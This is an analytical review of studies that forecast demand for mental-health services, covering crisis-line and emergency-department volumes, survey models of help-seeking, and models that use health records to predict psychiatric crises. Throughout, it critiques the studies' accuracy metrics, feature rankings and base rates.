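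A safer procedure is to fit the model on data up to a certain date, forecast the next few days, move the date forward and repeat. *Dynamics and Forecasting of Emergency Department Presentations* (2026) did this for 485 days of visits to a Romanian hospital, refitting Prophet before each forecast.

Liu and colleagues report that their best error at 3 days was 20% of the average of 29.93 posts a day, but that average doesn't match their dates. They say the 54,797 posts run from 31 January 2018 to 8 January 2021, a period of 1,074 days, which gives 51 posts a day and an error of 12%. The start date is probably wrong. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021), a team with many of the same members, analysed the same number of posts in *The Psychological and Behavioral Patterns of Online Psychological Help-Seekers*, and their data run from 2016 to 2020, which would give about 30 posts a day. Even if the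 reported average is right, a five-year average is a poor basis for judging the error, because the site received 179% more posts in 2020 than in 2019.

### What the SHAP ranking shows

Liu and colleagues added up the SHAP values for each feature set across all four horizons. The temporal features made up 70% of the total, the word categories 13%, the Covid-19 counts 10% and the topics 6%. Prophet's trend was the top feature at 1, 7 and 14 days, and its forecast was the top feature at 3 days. The ranking mostly shows that the forest relied on Prophet. The order among Prophet's outputs means little, because the forecast is the sum of two of the others.

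The ranking also differs from the accuracy results. The most accurate combinations at 1, 3 and 7 days left out the word categories, even though these got twice as much credit as the topics.

The researchers concluded from the SHAP plots that posting responded to cumulative cases and deaths but was not sensitive to new ones. That conclusion is doubtful. A cumulative count never falls, so it roughly indicates the date, and a forest can use it to separate the months before the outbreak from those after it. New cases were also the second-largest influence in the researchers' own explanation of the February peak.

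Huang and colleagues' results are another reason for caution. From January to March 2020, the daily number of posts rose with cumulative cases (a correlation of 0.77). From April to June the correlation was −0.25, and after that there was no significant relationship. The correlation with new cases was −0.27 in the first period and +0.27 in the second. A model trained on one wave of infections could therefore easily mispredict the next. The researchers also point out that lockdown moved people from face-to-face counselling to websites, so more posts do not necessarily mean more distress.

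The number of posts on One Psychology correlated best with help-seeking 13 days later on a second platform, run by a university with the education ministry (0.59, against 0.46 on the same day), so it could be useful as an early warning. But both series contain the same single surge, and the lag may simply reflect the time people took to find the second platform, which opened only on 31 January 2020.

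### Crisis lines, emergency departments and clinics

Studies of other services have also found that past demand does most of the work. de Boer, Mérelle and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting call and chat volumes at online helplines for mental health*, used about 250,000 chats and 175,000 calls to the Dutch suicide-prevention line 113, from 2017 to 2021. They compared several models with the simplest possible forecast, which repeats the number from the same weekday in an earlier week. SARIMA is a standard statistical model that predicts a day from the days before it, its own recent errors and the same weekday in previous weeks. The "simple model" is a straight-line trend with an adjustment for the day of the week, and the LSTM is a neural network designed for sequences. The errors for chats, as an average percentage of the day's actual number, were:

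| Days ahead | SARIMA | Repeating an earlier week | Simple model | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 11.6% | 12.8% | 15.2% |
| 7 | 9.6% | 11.6% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| 28 | 11.4% | 14.6% | 12.8% | – |
| 56 | 13.7% | 14.6% | 12.8% | – |

At the 2021 average of 224 chats a day, SARIMA's one-day error is about 19 chats, compared with 26 for repeating last week's numbers. Random variation alone would cause an error of about 12, so SARIMA removed about half of the avoidable error in repeating last week. Phone calls were harder to predict, with a one-day error of 10.8%, but the models ranked similarly. For both channels, the simple model became more accurate than SARIMA after five to seven weeks, when recent days were no longer much use for prediction.

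The LSTM did worse than repeating last week's number, though de Boer and colleagues note that more tuning might have improved it. *Machine Learning Versus Traditional Statistical Models for Emergency Department Volume Forecasting* (Huang, Okonkwo and colleagues, 2026) tested five methods on eight years of daily visits, for all causes, to an American emergency department, forecasting seven days ahead. SARIMA did about as well as the best machine-learning models, and the LSTM again did worse. Psychiatric emergencies are fewer, so their daily numbers vary proportionally more by chance, and percentage errors would probably be higher.

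Forecasts based on past demand cannot anticipate sudden events. When a well-known Dutch author died by suicide, chats to 113 rose markedly for about a week, but the death of an internationally known artist had no visible effect. de Boer and colleagues left such events out of their models because nobody can know about them in advance. SARIMA still adapted within days of the rise, without any information about its cause.

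A variable can be related to demand without improving a forecast. Okuma, Ishige and Kikuchi (2026), in *Evaluating a candidate predictor beyond statistical significance*, studied attendance at a Japanese psychiatric day-care unit that sees 15 to 18 people a day. In each of four years, there was a statistically significant tendency for more people to come on days with higher atmospheric pressure. The weekday and the attendance two weeks earlier already explained 55% to 69% of the variance in held-out data from later dates. Adding pressure raised this by half a percentage point on average and lowered it in one year. The average error changed by at most 0.06 people a day. Patients there attend on assigned weekdays, so the schedule leaves little for the weather to explain, though a crisis line might be different. A study that reports only significant relationships, or only SHAP rankings, has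 not shown that its features improve its forecasts.

In Okuma and colleagues' study, ordinary cross-validation gave nearly the same result as the test by date. A random split is therefore not always misleading, but it is much riskier when the data contain a surge and the features may reflect later days, as in the Chinese study.

### Calls that nobody answers

All of these forecasts are trained on recorded contacts, which differ from demand if many people fail to get through. Zhang and Ouyang (2026), in *Mental Health Support Hotlines as Capacity-Limited Services*, analysed one site of 12356, a hotline that China launched in May 2025. Over 163 days the site logged 68,371 call attempts, but operators assessed only 14,676, or 21%. About two thirds of the attempts came in the evening or at night, when callers were least likely to get through. The share assessed rose from 17.9% in September to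 28.1% in November, so a model trained only on assessed calls would have counted some of the extra capacity as extra demand.

The time of every call attempt is known, but the caller's problem is known only if an operator assessed the call. Zhang and Ouyang built a model in which the same underlying pattern over the day and over the months determines the number of calls, the mix of problems and the callers' characteristics. The model uses calls assessed at similar times to estimate what unassessed callers needed. It estimates that about 35 unassessed attempts a day involved suicidal thoughts, and that such thoughts were more common in unassessed attempts than in assessed calls. If evening callers had the same chance of assessment as daytime callers typically do, operators would assess an estimated 77 more calls a day, seven of them involving suicidal thoughts.

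The estimate depends on the assumption that callers who get through at a given time have the same problems as those who don't. But people in acute crisis might hang up sooner, or they might keep redialling until someone answers. Because callers are anonymous, someone who tries ten times counts as ten attempts, so the number of logged attempts is higher than the number of people seeking help, while the number of assessed calls is lower.

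### Estimating need by region

People who need help but never ask for it don't appear in any call log, so researchers have to estimate their number from surveys. Wang, Orpana and colleagues (2025) did this for Canada in *Development and Validation of Prediction Models*, using a national survey of about 65,000 people a year. People were counted as having a perceived need if they had received help for a mental-health or substance problem in the past year or felt they needed it. The need was unmet if they got too little or none of some type of help they needed. In 2018, 17.8% had a perceived need and 3.8% had an unmet one.

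Surveys of this kind have few participants in any one health region. The researchers therefore used synthetic estimation, which applies a model of individuals to the make-up of an area:

1. They trained a logistic regression on the 2018 survey to predict whether a person had a need. The features included age, sex, self-rated mental health, diagnosed mood and anxiety disorders, life stress and life satisfaction.
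2. For each area, they calculated the share of people in each category, such as the share who rated their mental health as poor.
3. They multiplied these shares by the regression weights, added them up and converted the sum into a predicted percentage for the area.

They trained separate models for Atlantic, central and western Canada, since a single national model worked well only in the largest provinces. The models distinguished well between individuals, with an AUC above 0.83 for perceived need and above 0.77 for unmet need. The researchers then applied them to the 2019 and 2020 surveys. For perceived need, the results ranged from nearly exact to wrong by a factor of two:

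| Area and year | Observed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, 2020 | 20.1% | 20.0% |
| Ontario, 2020 | 18.0% | 17.4% |
| Newfoundland and Labrador, 2020 | 19.4% | 15.2% |
| Prince Edward Island, 2019 | 20.9% | 16.3% |
| Saskatchewan, 2020 | 16.0% | 21.3% |
| Health region 1304 (New Brunswick), 2020 | 9.5% | 19.6% |

The researchers picked ten health regions at random. The predictions for those in Ontario were within 2.4 percentage points of the actual figures. For two regions in British Columbia, the 2020 predictions were off by 5.5 points, although the prediction for the whole province was almost perfect.

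Wang and colleagues did not compare the models with a simple baseline, but their figures allow the comparison. Assuming that every province would have the 2018 national rate gives an average error of 1.7 percentage points for perceived need in 2019 and 2020, compared with 2.0 for the models. For unmet need, both average errors are 0.7 points. These averages count every province equally, and the models were clearly better in British Columbia, where the rate was rising. Some of the errors in small provinces probably come from noise in the survey. On Prince Edward Island, the observed rate went from 14.4% to 20.9% to 16.9% in three years, and no model could be expected to predict that.

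The models' 2020 predictions also weren't true forecasts, because they used answers from the 2020 survey. To predict a future year, planners would first have to predict how many people will rate their mental health as poor, which is nearly as hard as forecasting the demand for help. The models are more useful for years when the survey omits the questions about need but still asks the others.

### Years ahead

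Forecasts over several years depend on assumptions about how people and services will change. In July 2022 the United States introduced the number 988 for its national suicide-prevention line. Vibrant Emotional Health, which runs the line, had estimated demand in *988 Serviceable Populations and Contact Volume Projections* (2020). In a later version for Washington State, Vibrant Emotional Health (2021) projected 6 to 12 million calls, chats and texts nationally in the first year and 13 to 41 million in the fifth.

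Actual use has been below even the lowest of these projections. *Use of the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* reports 8.05 million contacts in 2024, including those passed on to other services such as the Veterans Crisis Line, while the low projection implies about 9.5 million. The gap has since widened. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) reports 23.3 million contacts from the launch up to March 2026, while the low projection implies about 34 million. Monthly contacts have more than doubled, so the forecasters were right that demand would grow, but they had no record of how people respond to a shorter number. A planner estimating how many people will call also has to allow for repeat contacts. In 2024 there were 23.7 contacts per 1,000 Americans, from an estimated 16 people.

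Yearly forecasts can do better where a long and stable record exists. *Predicting the hospitalization burdens of patients with mental disease* (2025) compared models of yearly psychiatric admissions. The three best time-series models missed the 2022 figure of 9,495 by between 168 and 400, while repeating the 2021 figure would have missed by 1,079. But the researchers chose these models for their accuracy in the same three years they report, so the models may be less accurate in later years.

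Projections of how much care a country will need depend even more on definitions. *Trends in physical and mental health needs across generations in Australia* (2025) estimates that 2.7 million Australians will see a psychiatrist or psychologist in 2028. They will have about 15 million consultations if they go as often as past patients did, and about 26.5 million if they receive what treatment guidelines recommend. *Psychotherapeutic Care in Austria 2026–2040* (2026) simulated several policies for expanding psychotherapy. The ranking of the policies was the same whether 5% or 12% of the population needed therapy, but under one of them, capacity would exceed the need at 5% and cover only about half of it at 12%.

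## Can surveys show who will seek help?

Surveys record what call logs and attendance figures leave out, such as how distressed people are, what they think of therapy and whether they plan to try it. Models trained on survey answers predict people's intentions fairly well, but their actions less well. The highest accuracy figures come from models that sort people by the care they have already had, which is easier than forecasting future use.

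### Forecasts over six months

Few researchers have asked people whether they would seek help and then followed them to see whether they did. In *Ready, Willing and Able?*, Tomczyk, Schomerus and colleagues (2020) followed 188 German adults who had depressive symptoms and were not in treatment. Within six months, 47 of them (25%) had sought help from a psychiatrist, psychotherapist or clinical psychologist. At the start, these 47 had rated their likelihood of doing so at 4.4 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.5 for the others. The correlation between intention and action was 0.40, so intention alone accounted for about 16% of the variance in who sought help.

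Juergensen and colleagues, a team that included several of the same researchers, repeated the design with 1,368 members of an online panel. They admitted only people who scored at least 8 out of 27 on a depression questionnaire, and excluded those who fell below 8 when they answered it again 36 hours later. They trained three models, all of them weighted sums with penalties for large weights, and tested them on held-out data:

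| Target | Accuracy | Leading features (weight, where reported) |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to professional help | 58% of variance explained | Autonomous motivation (0.20), self-stigma (−0.13), attitude to treatment for one's own problems (0.09) |
| Intention to turn to a health professional | 46% of variance explained | Intention to turn to other professionals, such as teachers or priests (0.40), intention to turn to family, friends or colleagues (0.29), attitude to professional help (0.28), autonomous motivation (0.27), age (0.27) |
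| Turning to a health professional within six months | 71% balanced accuracy | Intention to do so, age, depression severity, intention to turn to other professionals |

Autonomous motivation means wanting help for one's own reasons rather than because others expect it. Self-stigma means thinking less of oneself for needing help. Attitudes and intentions have different scales, so the weights are comparable only within a row.

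The most important features differ between attitudes, intentions and actual help-seeking. Attitudes depend mostly on general beliefs about treatment and about oneself. Intentions also depend on age, on what other people would approve of and on whether people consider themselves ill. In the model of actual help-seeking, only four features had a significant weight, and attitudes, motivation and stigma were not among them. They may still influence help-seeking by changing intention, which the model already includes. This model also used data from fewer people (983), which makes weak influences harder to detect. Earlier treatment, for example, was a significant predictor until the researchers corrected for the number of features they had tested.

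Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a model that predicted that nobody would seek help would score 50%. If the model here was right about 71% of those who sought help and 71% of those who didn't, it would have flagged 225 of the 317 people who sought help and 193 of the 666 who did not. About 54% of the people flagged would be people who sought help, compared with 32% of all 983 people. That would be useful for deciding whom to send a reminder, but the model would be wrong about nearly half of the people it flagged.

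The definition of help also affects what the model learned. Of the 317 people, 239 had gone to a family doctor, 119 to a psychologist, psychotherapist or psychiatrist, and 52 to a counsellor; some had gone to more than one. A visit counted even if the person had gone partly for other complaints. Juergensen and colleagues suggest this may explain why older people were more likely to seek help, since they see their doctors more often and have more chances to mention a psychological problem.

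### Why intentions are easier to predict than actions

The figures for intention and action use different measures, so 71% does not mean that action was easier to predict. Assuming the model's scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for people who sought help and one for the rest, a balanced accuracy of 71% corresponds to explaining roughly 21% of the variance, less than half the figure for intention.

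One reason for the difference is that people report their intentions in the same questionnaire as most of the features. The strongest predictors of whether people intended to turn to a health professional were their answers about other sources of help in the same list of fifteen. Juergensen and colleagues interpret this as a general willingness to seek help. But some people also tend to choose high numbers whatever the question, which would produce the same correlation. That habit can help a model predict another answer on the list, but it is much less useful for predicting what someone does three months later.

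The delay also matters because over six months, symptoms may fade or worsen, and people may forget their plans or have no chance to act on them. Tomczyk and colleagues note that people in Germany waited an average of 12.5 weeks between first contacting a mental-health professional and their first appointment. They also point out that a single rating cannot distinguish a vague idea of getting help from a plan to talk to a psychotherapist next week.

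Finally, a person either seeks help or does not. If someone has a 30% chance of seeing a doctor about their mood, even a model that estimated this chance exactly could not tell whether they would go. An intention rated from 1 to 7 can reflect the 30% directly, so it depends less on chance.

Intentions are also hard to predict without the right features. Aldhamri, Alshehri and colleagues (2026), in *Help-Seeking Intentions and Preferred Sources for Mental Health Problems Among University Students*, surveyed 248 students in Riyadh. Their regression used age, sex, field of study, academic level, grades, earlier psychiatric visits and whether the student had relatives with a mental illness. These features explained 8.4% of the variance in the intention to seek formal help, or about 5% after a standard adjustment for the number of features. Sex was the only significant predictor. The researchers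 did not test the regression on held-out data.

Beliefs are better predictors than background facts. In *Mental health help-seeking intentions among health workers* (2026), two features, perceived need for help and perceived stigma, explained 22% of the variance in intention among 470 Malaysian health workers. The final model in *Mental Health Literacy, Positive Mental Health, and Help-Seeking Intention* (2026), a study of nursing students, explained 12.6% after adjustment. It included attitudes and knowledge but neither social norms nor perceived control, two of the three influences on intention in the theory of planned behaviour. The comparison is rough because the samples and questionnaires differ, but it agrees with the German results. The background facts already in administrative records are therefore a poor substitute for asking people what they think.

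### When intention and action point in different directions

A model that predicts intention to seek help can't always stand in for one that predicts actual help-seeking, because intention and action don't always depend on the same things in the same way. Among young people who had moved within China for work or study, *Mental Health Help-Seeking Among Young Internal Migrants in China* (2025) found that those under more psychological stress had a weaker intention to seek professional help but were more likely to have actually sought it. A service that used predicted intention to forecast demand would therefore expect the least demand from the most stressed people. Because the help-seeking happened before the survey, stress may have driven some people to get help, or they may have sought help because of symptoms that also raised their stress scores.

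Estimates of how many people fail to act on their intentions are uncertain. Zhao, Amanvermez and colleagues (2025), in *Research Review*, combined 62 studies of college students with mental-health problems. On average, 41% intended to seek formal help and 28% had sought it. The difference doesn't measure how many students failed to follow through, because the two averages come from largely different sets of studies, and 13 of the 21 studies of intention measured whether students felt they needed help. The share who had sought help also varied so much between studies that a new study could plausibly find anything from 15% to 47%.

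Some of that variation is between groups of students. About 34% of those with depression had sought help, compared with 12% of those with alcohol or drug problems. Recruitment methods may also explain some of it. In studies that paid participants, 35% had sought help, compared with 24% in the others. Zhao and colleagues do not establish why, but survey results depend on who agrees to answer.

In *Psychological help-seeking behaviours amongst those living with Inflammatory Bowel Disease* (2026), patients reported a moderately strong intention to seek professional help if they had negative emotions, yet 59.8% had previously had such emotions without seeking help. The paper also cites an estimate that people act on their intentions about half the time. Like the survey of people with probable eating disorders, this one asked about future plans and past behaviour, so only studies like the two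 German ones can show how often people carry out their plans.

### Classifying people by the care they have had

Donnelly and colleagues selected 11,018 people aged 18 to 34 from the 2015 to 2020 rounds of the National Survey on Drug Use and Health, an annual American survey. All had seriously thought about killing themselves in the past year, and 44.7% had used mental-health care in the same year. The researchers trained a random forest on 70% of the sample, and it reached an AUC of 0.85 on the other 30%. Of the people the model classified as users of care, 72% had used it. Of those it classified as non-users, 80% had not, compared with 55.3% of the whole sample.

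Five of the 23 features had above-average SHAP values: depression (0.085), race and ethnicity (0.060), sex (0.052), sexual orientation (0.030) and private health insurance (0.021). The decision tree built from these five divided the sample into 14 groups. Predicted use was highest (69.1%) in the group of 1,451 white women with depression and private insurance, and lowest (16.9%) in the group of 854 men without depression who were Asian, Black, Hispanic or Native American.

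The tree also shows the groups in which a feature mattered. Among men with depression who were not white, 49.4% of those who were gay or bisexual had used care, compared with 34.5% of those who were heterosexual. Private insurance made a smaller difference of 4 to 6 percentage points, and only in some groups of women. Even in the group with the highest rate of use, about three in ten people had gone without care, while one in six people in the group with the lowest rate had received it.

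Donnelly and colleagues' AUC of 0.85 is higher than that of any forecast in this section, but their task was easier because their features and target describe the same twelve months. A person may have become depressed and then sought treatment, or may have learned to recognise the symptoms of depression during treatment. Wang and colleagues' Canadian models of perceived need had a similar AUC, and their features and target also came from the same interviews.

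The percentages also describe the sample and not necessarily the country. These surveys don't give everyone the same chance of being selected, so they come with weights that restore the proportions of the population. Donnelly and colleagues left the weights out because most machine-learning algorithms assume a random sample and little software can handle complex survey designs. Wang and colleagues used them in all their analyses. Donnelly and colleagues also could not tell whether some people had taken part in more than one year. If some had, their answers may be in both the training and test data, which would make the model look slightly better than it is.

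Other recent models have the same problem with timing. Funnell, Martin-Key and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying predictors of formal help-seeking for premenstrual symptoms*, trained boosted trees on a British survey to predict who had sought formal help for these symptoms. They dropped age because the survey recorded people's age when they answered, not when they first sought help. The same reasoning would exclude many other features, including current symptoms, which treatment may have changed.

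In *Formal Abductive Explanations for Navigating Mental Health Help-Seeking and Diversity*, Sonna, Momo and Grastien (2026) trained a neural network on survey answers from 1,257 technology workers, 635 of whom had sought treatment. It classified 74% correctly, compared with 51% for always guessing the larger group. The inputs included whether workers knew about their employer's mental-health benefits, which some may have learned about only because they sought treatment.

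Their explanations, unlike SHAP's, are minimal sets of answers that guarantee a prediction whatever the other answers are. To find a set, an algorithm removes one answer at a time and checks whether any combination of values for the removed answers could change the prediction. If so, it restores the answer it just removed. For one worker, eight of the 19 answers were enough, including a family history of mental illness and being comfortable discussing mental health with colleagues.

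The method can also show when a prediction depends on a particular feature. For 393 workers (31%), no set of answers that left out gender could guarantee the model's prediction, which for 290 of them was that they had not sought treatment. For 627 workers, the prediction could not be guaranteed without family history. The guarantee applies only to the model's output, and the model was wrong about one worker in four.

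*Mental Health Help-Seeking Among College Students* (2026), a conference abstract, has a different target, a "service gap" that stands for unmet need. The researchers surveyed 4,235 students in Shanghai between 2018 and 2022 and trained boosted trees on the answers. The strongest predictors included the balance of interest and barriers, perceived need, earlier counselling and socioeconomic status. The abstract gives no accuracy figure, so readers can't judge how much these predictors explain. Perceived need may also be a leading predictor partly by definition, if only students with a need could be counted as having an unmet one. The more useful finding may be that students became less open to professional help after the pandemic, because a model trained on the 2018 answers might not have worked well by 2022.

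### Who accepts an offer of help?

Some researchers avoid the timing problem by offering people help and recording who takes it up. Rackoff and Newman (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Predict Uptake to an Online Self‐Guided Intervention*, used data from a trial that gave 301 stressed American students access to an online stress programme. The students first answered questions about their background, symptoms and interest in treatment, and 158 (52%) then clicked their personal link to the programme, which counted as uptake.

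The researchers trained four kinds of model on 234 students and tested them on the other 67. The best, a linear support vector machine, had an AUC of 0.70 and classified 70% of the test students correctly. An elastic-net logistic regression had the same AUC. A more flexible support vector machine had an AUC of 0.95 on the training data but only 0.63 on the test data, a clear case of overfitting.

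Rackoff and Newman tested for significant differences between the models, but not whether the models did better than chance. They found no significant differences, which is unsurprising with 67 test cases. A standard formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.57 to 0.83 for an AUC of 0.70 in a test group of this size. The model is therefore probably better than guessing, but the data can't show whether it is weak or good. The researchers also chose the best model by its results on the test data, so its score is probably slightly too high.

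Most of the accuracy came from one yes-or-no question, whether the student was currently interested in seeking treatment. It had the largest average SHAP value (0.09), ahead of sexual orientation (0.05) and being male (0.03). Of the 181 students who said yes, 64% clicked the link, compared with 36% of the other 120. Predicting uptake from this answer alone would have been right for 64% of the sample, with an AUC of about 0.63, so the other features added little. Rackoff and Newman recommend the question to services that want to predict uptake, which seems sensible because it takes almost no effort to ask.

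A larger study with more features did no better. *EngageTriBoost* (Cho, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed a trial at four American universities that offered online counselling to 1,673 students at elevated risk of suicide. Only 37.5% ever logged in. The study combined three boosted-tree models trained on 108 features from a survey taken before the offer. In predicting who would log in, the combined model had an AUC of 0.67 on held-out data, compared with 0.66 for a random forest and 0.60 for logistic regression. It classified 64% of students correctly, barely more than the 62.5% from predicting that nobody would log in.

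The same study shows how misleading accuracy can be. Cho and colleagues report that their combined model predicted whether students would post no message, one message or several with 84% accuracy, the highest of the eight models they compared. But 355 students posted a message and 168 posted two or more. Depending on whether the 355 include the 168, always predicting no message would have been right for 69% to 79% of students. The combined model's AUC was 0.52, close to chance and lower than the 0.56 of ordinary logistic regression. Cho and colleagues also used SHAP to find features associated with engagement, such as chronic pain, stigma and alcohol use. For messages, at least, such a ranking explains the predictions of a model that barely distinguishes between the groups of students.

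Earlier models performed similarly or worse. Rackoff and Newman cite a model for online eating-disorder programmes that predicted that everyone in the test data would take up a programme, and had an AUC of 0.50. Another model, for an Australian service with 15,882 users, had an AUC of 0.66, but its researchers did not describe a held-out test.

### Why sex matters in some studies and not in others

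Men are often said to seek help less than women, but the studies disagree about whether sex helps to predict it:

| Study | What counted | Men compared with women |
|---|---|---|
| Donnelly and colleagues | Any mental-health care in the past year | Less likely |
| Rackoff and Newman | Clicking the link to an online programme | Less likely (37% against 56%) |
| Aldhamri and colleagues | Intention to see a mental-health specialist | Weaker (3.2 against 4.1 out of 7) |
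| Aldhamri and colleagues | Intention to see a general physician | No significant difference |
| Aldhamri and colleagues | Intention to ask one's father | Stronger (3.5 against 2.6 out of 7) |
| Tomczyk and colleagues | Seeing a specialist within six months | About the same (24% against 26%) |
| Juergensen and colleagues | Seeing a family doctor, specialist or counsellor within six months | No significant difference |

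Part of the explanation is the kind of help being measured. In the Saudi survey, men were less willing than women to see a specialist but more willing to turn to their fathers, relatives or religious figures. Men and women were equally reluctant to see a general physician. Most of the Germans whom Juergensen and colleagues counted as help-seekers had been to a family doctor. A study that counts only specialists may therefore find a difference between men and women that disappears when family doctors are included.

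This can't be the whole explanation, because Tomczyk and colleagues counted only specialists and also found almost no difference. But their sample had only 55 men, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference. Recruitment probably matters too. Juergensen and colleagues recruited enough men to make up 35% of their sample, to match the share of men among people with diagnosed depression. They suspect that this attracted men with an unusual interest in the subject. Tomczyk and colleagues recruited through advertisements describing depressive symptoms, and men who answer those may already be more open to help than most. Donnelly and colleagues used a general population survey.

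A feature's rank also depends on which other features the model includes. Donnelly and colleagues had no data on attitudes or intentions. If men are less likely to use care because they prefer to manage alone, as the researchers suggest, sex is the only feature in their model that can reflect this. The German models include attitudes, motivation and intention, so sex adds information only if it makes a difference beyond these. Sex can therefore rank high in one study and low in another even if men and women differ in the same way in both, and a high rank does not show that men need less help.

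The country may matter as well. In an Australian service cited by Rackoff and Newman, men were more likely than women to take up the online programmes. Rackoff and Newman suggest that public campaigns in Australia may have reduced the stigma that discourages men from using services. A model trained on their American students would probably have ranked Australian men too low. They advise building and testing such models in settings similar to those where people will use them.

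## Can clinical records show who will need urgent care?

Clinical records are updated each time a patient calls, attends or misses an appointment, whereas surveys usually question people only once. Models trained on these records can rank a service's patients fairly well by their risk of a crisis in the coming weeks. Most of the patients they flag do not have a crisis in that time, because few patients have one in any given month. Researchers have not yet shown that acting on the flags prevents crises.

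### Weekly predictions in Birmingham

In *Machine learning model to predict mental health crises from electronic health records*, Garriga, Mas and colleagues (2022) used the records of 17,122 patients of the National Health Service (NHS) mental-health trust for Birmingham and Solihull, England. They counted a crisis event whenever a patient urgently needed a service such as emergency assessment, home treatment or admission. Each crisis episode contained 24 events on average, so the model predicts the start of a new episode, after at least one week without any event. Every week, it estimates each patient's chance of starting one within 28 days.

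The researchers built 198 features, including age, diagnosis, the latest risk assessments and the number of weeks since the last event of each kind, such as a referral. They trained boosted trees on records up to the end of 2017, chose the settings on the first half of 2018 and tested the model on July to November 2018, where it reached an AUC of 0.797. A logistic regression that used only the diagnosis and the time since the last crisis reached 0.746, and a decision tree built from the indicators the trust's doctors look at reached 0.736. A model with just eight features about past crises, contacts and admissions reached 0.781, about two thirds of the way from the better baseline to the full model.

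The study included only patients who had already had at least two crisis episodes. The model therefore predicts relapse and can't pick out someone who is heading for a first crisis.

### What the predictions depend on

The features with the largest average SHAP values included the number of past crisis episodes, the length of the last one, unplanned contacts, missed appointments and age. Garriga and colleagues also plotted SHAP values against the time since each kind of event, which shows how long an event continues to affect the prediction:

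| Event | How long it affected the predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Unplanned contact with the patient | About 2 weeks, with the largest short-term effect |
| Contact with the patient's carer | 10 weeks |
| Missed appointment | 16 weeks |
| Referral | Raised it for about 25 weeks, then lowered it |
| Crisis | Raised it for about 29 weeks, then lowered it |
| Assessment that found a suicide risk or substance misuse | 1 to 2 years |

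A past crisis can lower the predicted risk because everyone in this study had had at least two, so a patient whose last crisis was a year ago is doing better than most. The plots don't show why an event matters. Someone may miss an appointment because they are too unwell to come or because they feel better, but the model only learns that a crisis follows a missed appointment more often than usual.

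The model gives a lower risk score when an event is absent from a patient's record. For example, a patient who has never been in hospital has an empty value for that feature, which lowers the score. The AUC fell to 0.617 for patients about whom the trust had recorded nothing for a year or more. The most useful features describe recent events, and these patients have none on record, so the model has little information to distinguish between them. Some have recovered and others have stopped coming while still ill, but their records look the same.

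For patients with a record in the past month, the AUC was 0.765, which is also below the overall figure. This is probably because the overall figure includes many easy comparisons between patients the trust saw recently and patients it had not seen for months. A team ranking its current patients should therefore expect an AUC closer to 0.765. The AUC was also 7% lower for Black patients than for white patients, which Garriga and colleagues did not try to explain. Records are a biased measure of need in any case, because they cover only the care that people received.

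### Why most flags are wrong

Across the whole dataset, a crisis began within 28 days after 4.0% of the weekly predictions. The model flagged 58% of these cases (its sensitivity) and did not flag 85% of the others (its specificity). Of 10,000 weekly predictions, 400 would precede a crisis, and the model would flag 232 of them and miss 168. It would also wrongly flag 15% of the other 9,600, or 1,440, so only 232 of its 1,672 flags, about one in seven, would be correct. Those 232 flags would represent fewer than 232 crises, possibly as few as 58, because the model can correctly flag the same crisis in each of the four weeks before it.

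Crises followed 1.9% of predictions for patients with organic disorders, such as dementia, and 7.2% for patients with personality disorders. At the model's overall sensitivity and specificity, 7% of flags would be right in the first group and 23% in the second. The overall crisis rate of 4.0% may also be too high for the months used to test the model. If 4% were the true rate, giving every patient a 4% chance would produce a mean squared error of 0.038. The model's error was 0.028, and a model with this AUC couldn't reduce the error that much. The true rate was therefore probably nearer 3%, at which about one flag in nine would be right.

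A service can reduce false alarms by flagging fewer people. In *A local outpatient practice-level prediction model for short-term psychiatric emergency presentation*, Havlik, Tyrrell and colleagues (2026) used a statewide health-record exchange to predict which patients of a Montana psychiatry practice would go to an emergency department for a psychiatric or substance-related problem within 30 days. The model made a prediction on each day a patient saw a health-care provider. Only 2.1% of predictions were followed by such an emergency visit, but the researchers set a high threshold for flagging patients, based on how many the practice could contact. At that threshold, specificity was 97.5%, and 29% of flags were followed by an emergency visit within 30 days.

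The random forest had an AUC of 0.85, compared with about 0.75 for a logistic regression with seven simple features. As in Birmingham, most of the top predictors measured past service use, including 14 of the 20 features with the largest SHAP values. Only 68 patients in the test data had such an emergency, so the share of flags that were correct could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 44%.

Models for adolescents have the same difficulty. Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models for Predicting Mental Health Crises in Adolescents*, found only five studies, four American and one Australian, with AUCs from 0.68 to 0.88. They rated all five at high risk of bias, mainly because hardly any had been tested on outside data or checked for whether the predicted probabilities matched what happened. The model with the highest AUC predicted suicide-related admissions after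 discharge from hospital, and 6% of its flags were right. The model with the lowest AUC searched the notes of 73 patients for past suicide attempts rather than predicting future events. It found 83% of the patients with a past attempt but also flagged 78% of those without one, which is little better than flagging people at random. The review's figures need some care because it reports the AUC of one suicide-attempt model as 0.72 in the introduction and as 0.81 to 0.86 in a table.

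Repeat visits to emergency departments are far more common than crises. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Enhance Machine Learning Interpretability and Predictive Performance*, studied 42,464 emergency visits by people with mental-health diagnoses at one hospital in Alabama. After 27% of these visits, the patient returned within 30 days. The AUC of their best model was only 0.76, lower than in Birmingham, yet 72% of its flags were right:

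| Study | Outcome | How common | Share of cases caught | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garriga and colleagues | Crisis within 28 days | 4.0% | 58% | 14% (calculated) |
| Havlik and colleagues | Psychiatric emergency visit within 30 days | 2.1% | 49% | 29% |
| Best adolescent model in Al-Juhani and colleagues | Suicide-related admission after discharge | About 2% (calculated) | 80% | 6% |
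| Ahmed and colleagues | Return to the emergency department within 30 days | 27% | 34% | 72% |

### Do the models work in other hospitals?

Garriga's and Havlik's teams each tested their model only where they had trained it. Taquet, Fazel and Rush (2025), in *Transdiagnostic early warning score for psychiatric hospitalisation*, trained a model on patients of 15 American organisations and tested it on 6,556 patients of five others. The model predicts whether an outpatient will enter a psychiatric hospital within six months. The researchers chose a regression because people can interpret it. It uses age, gender, diagnosis, and clinicians' ratings, made at ordinary visits, of how ill the patient is and how well they function in daily life. For each rating, it uses the average over six months and how much the rating fluctuated between visits.

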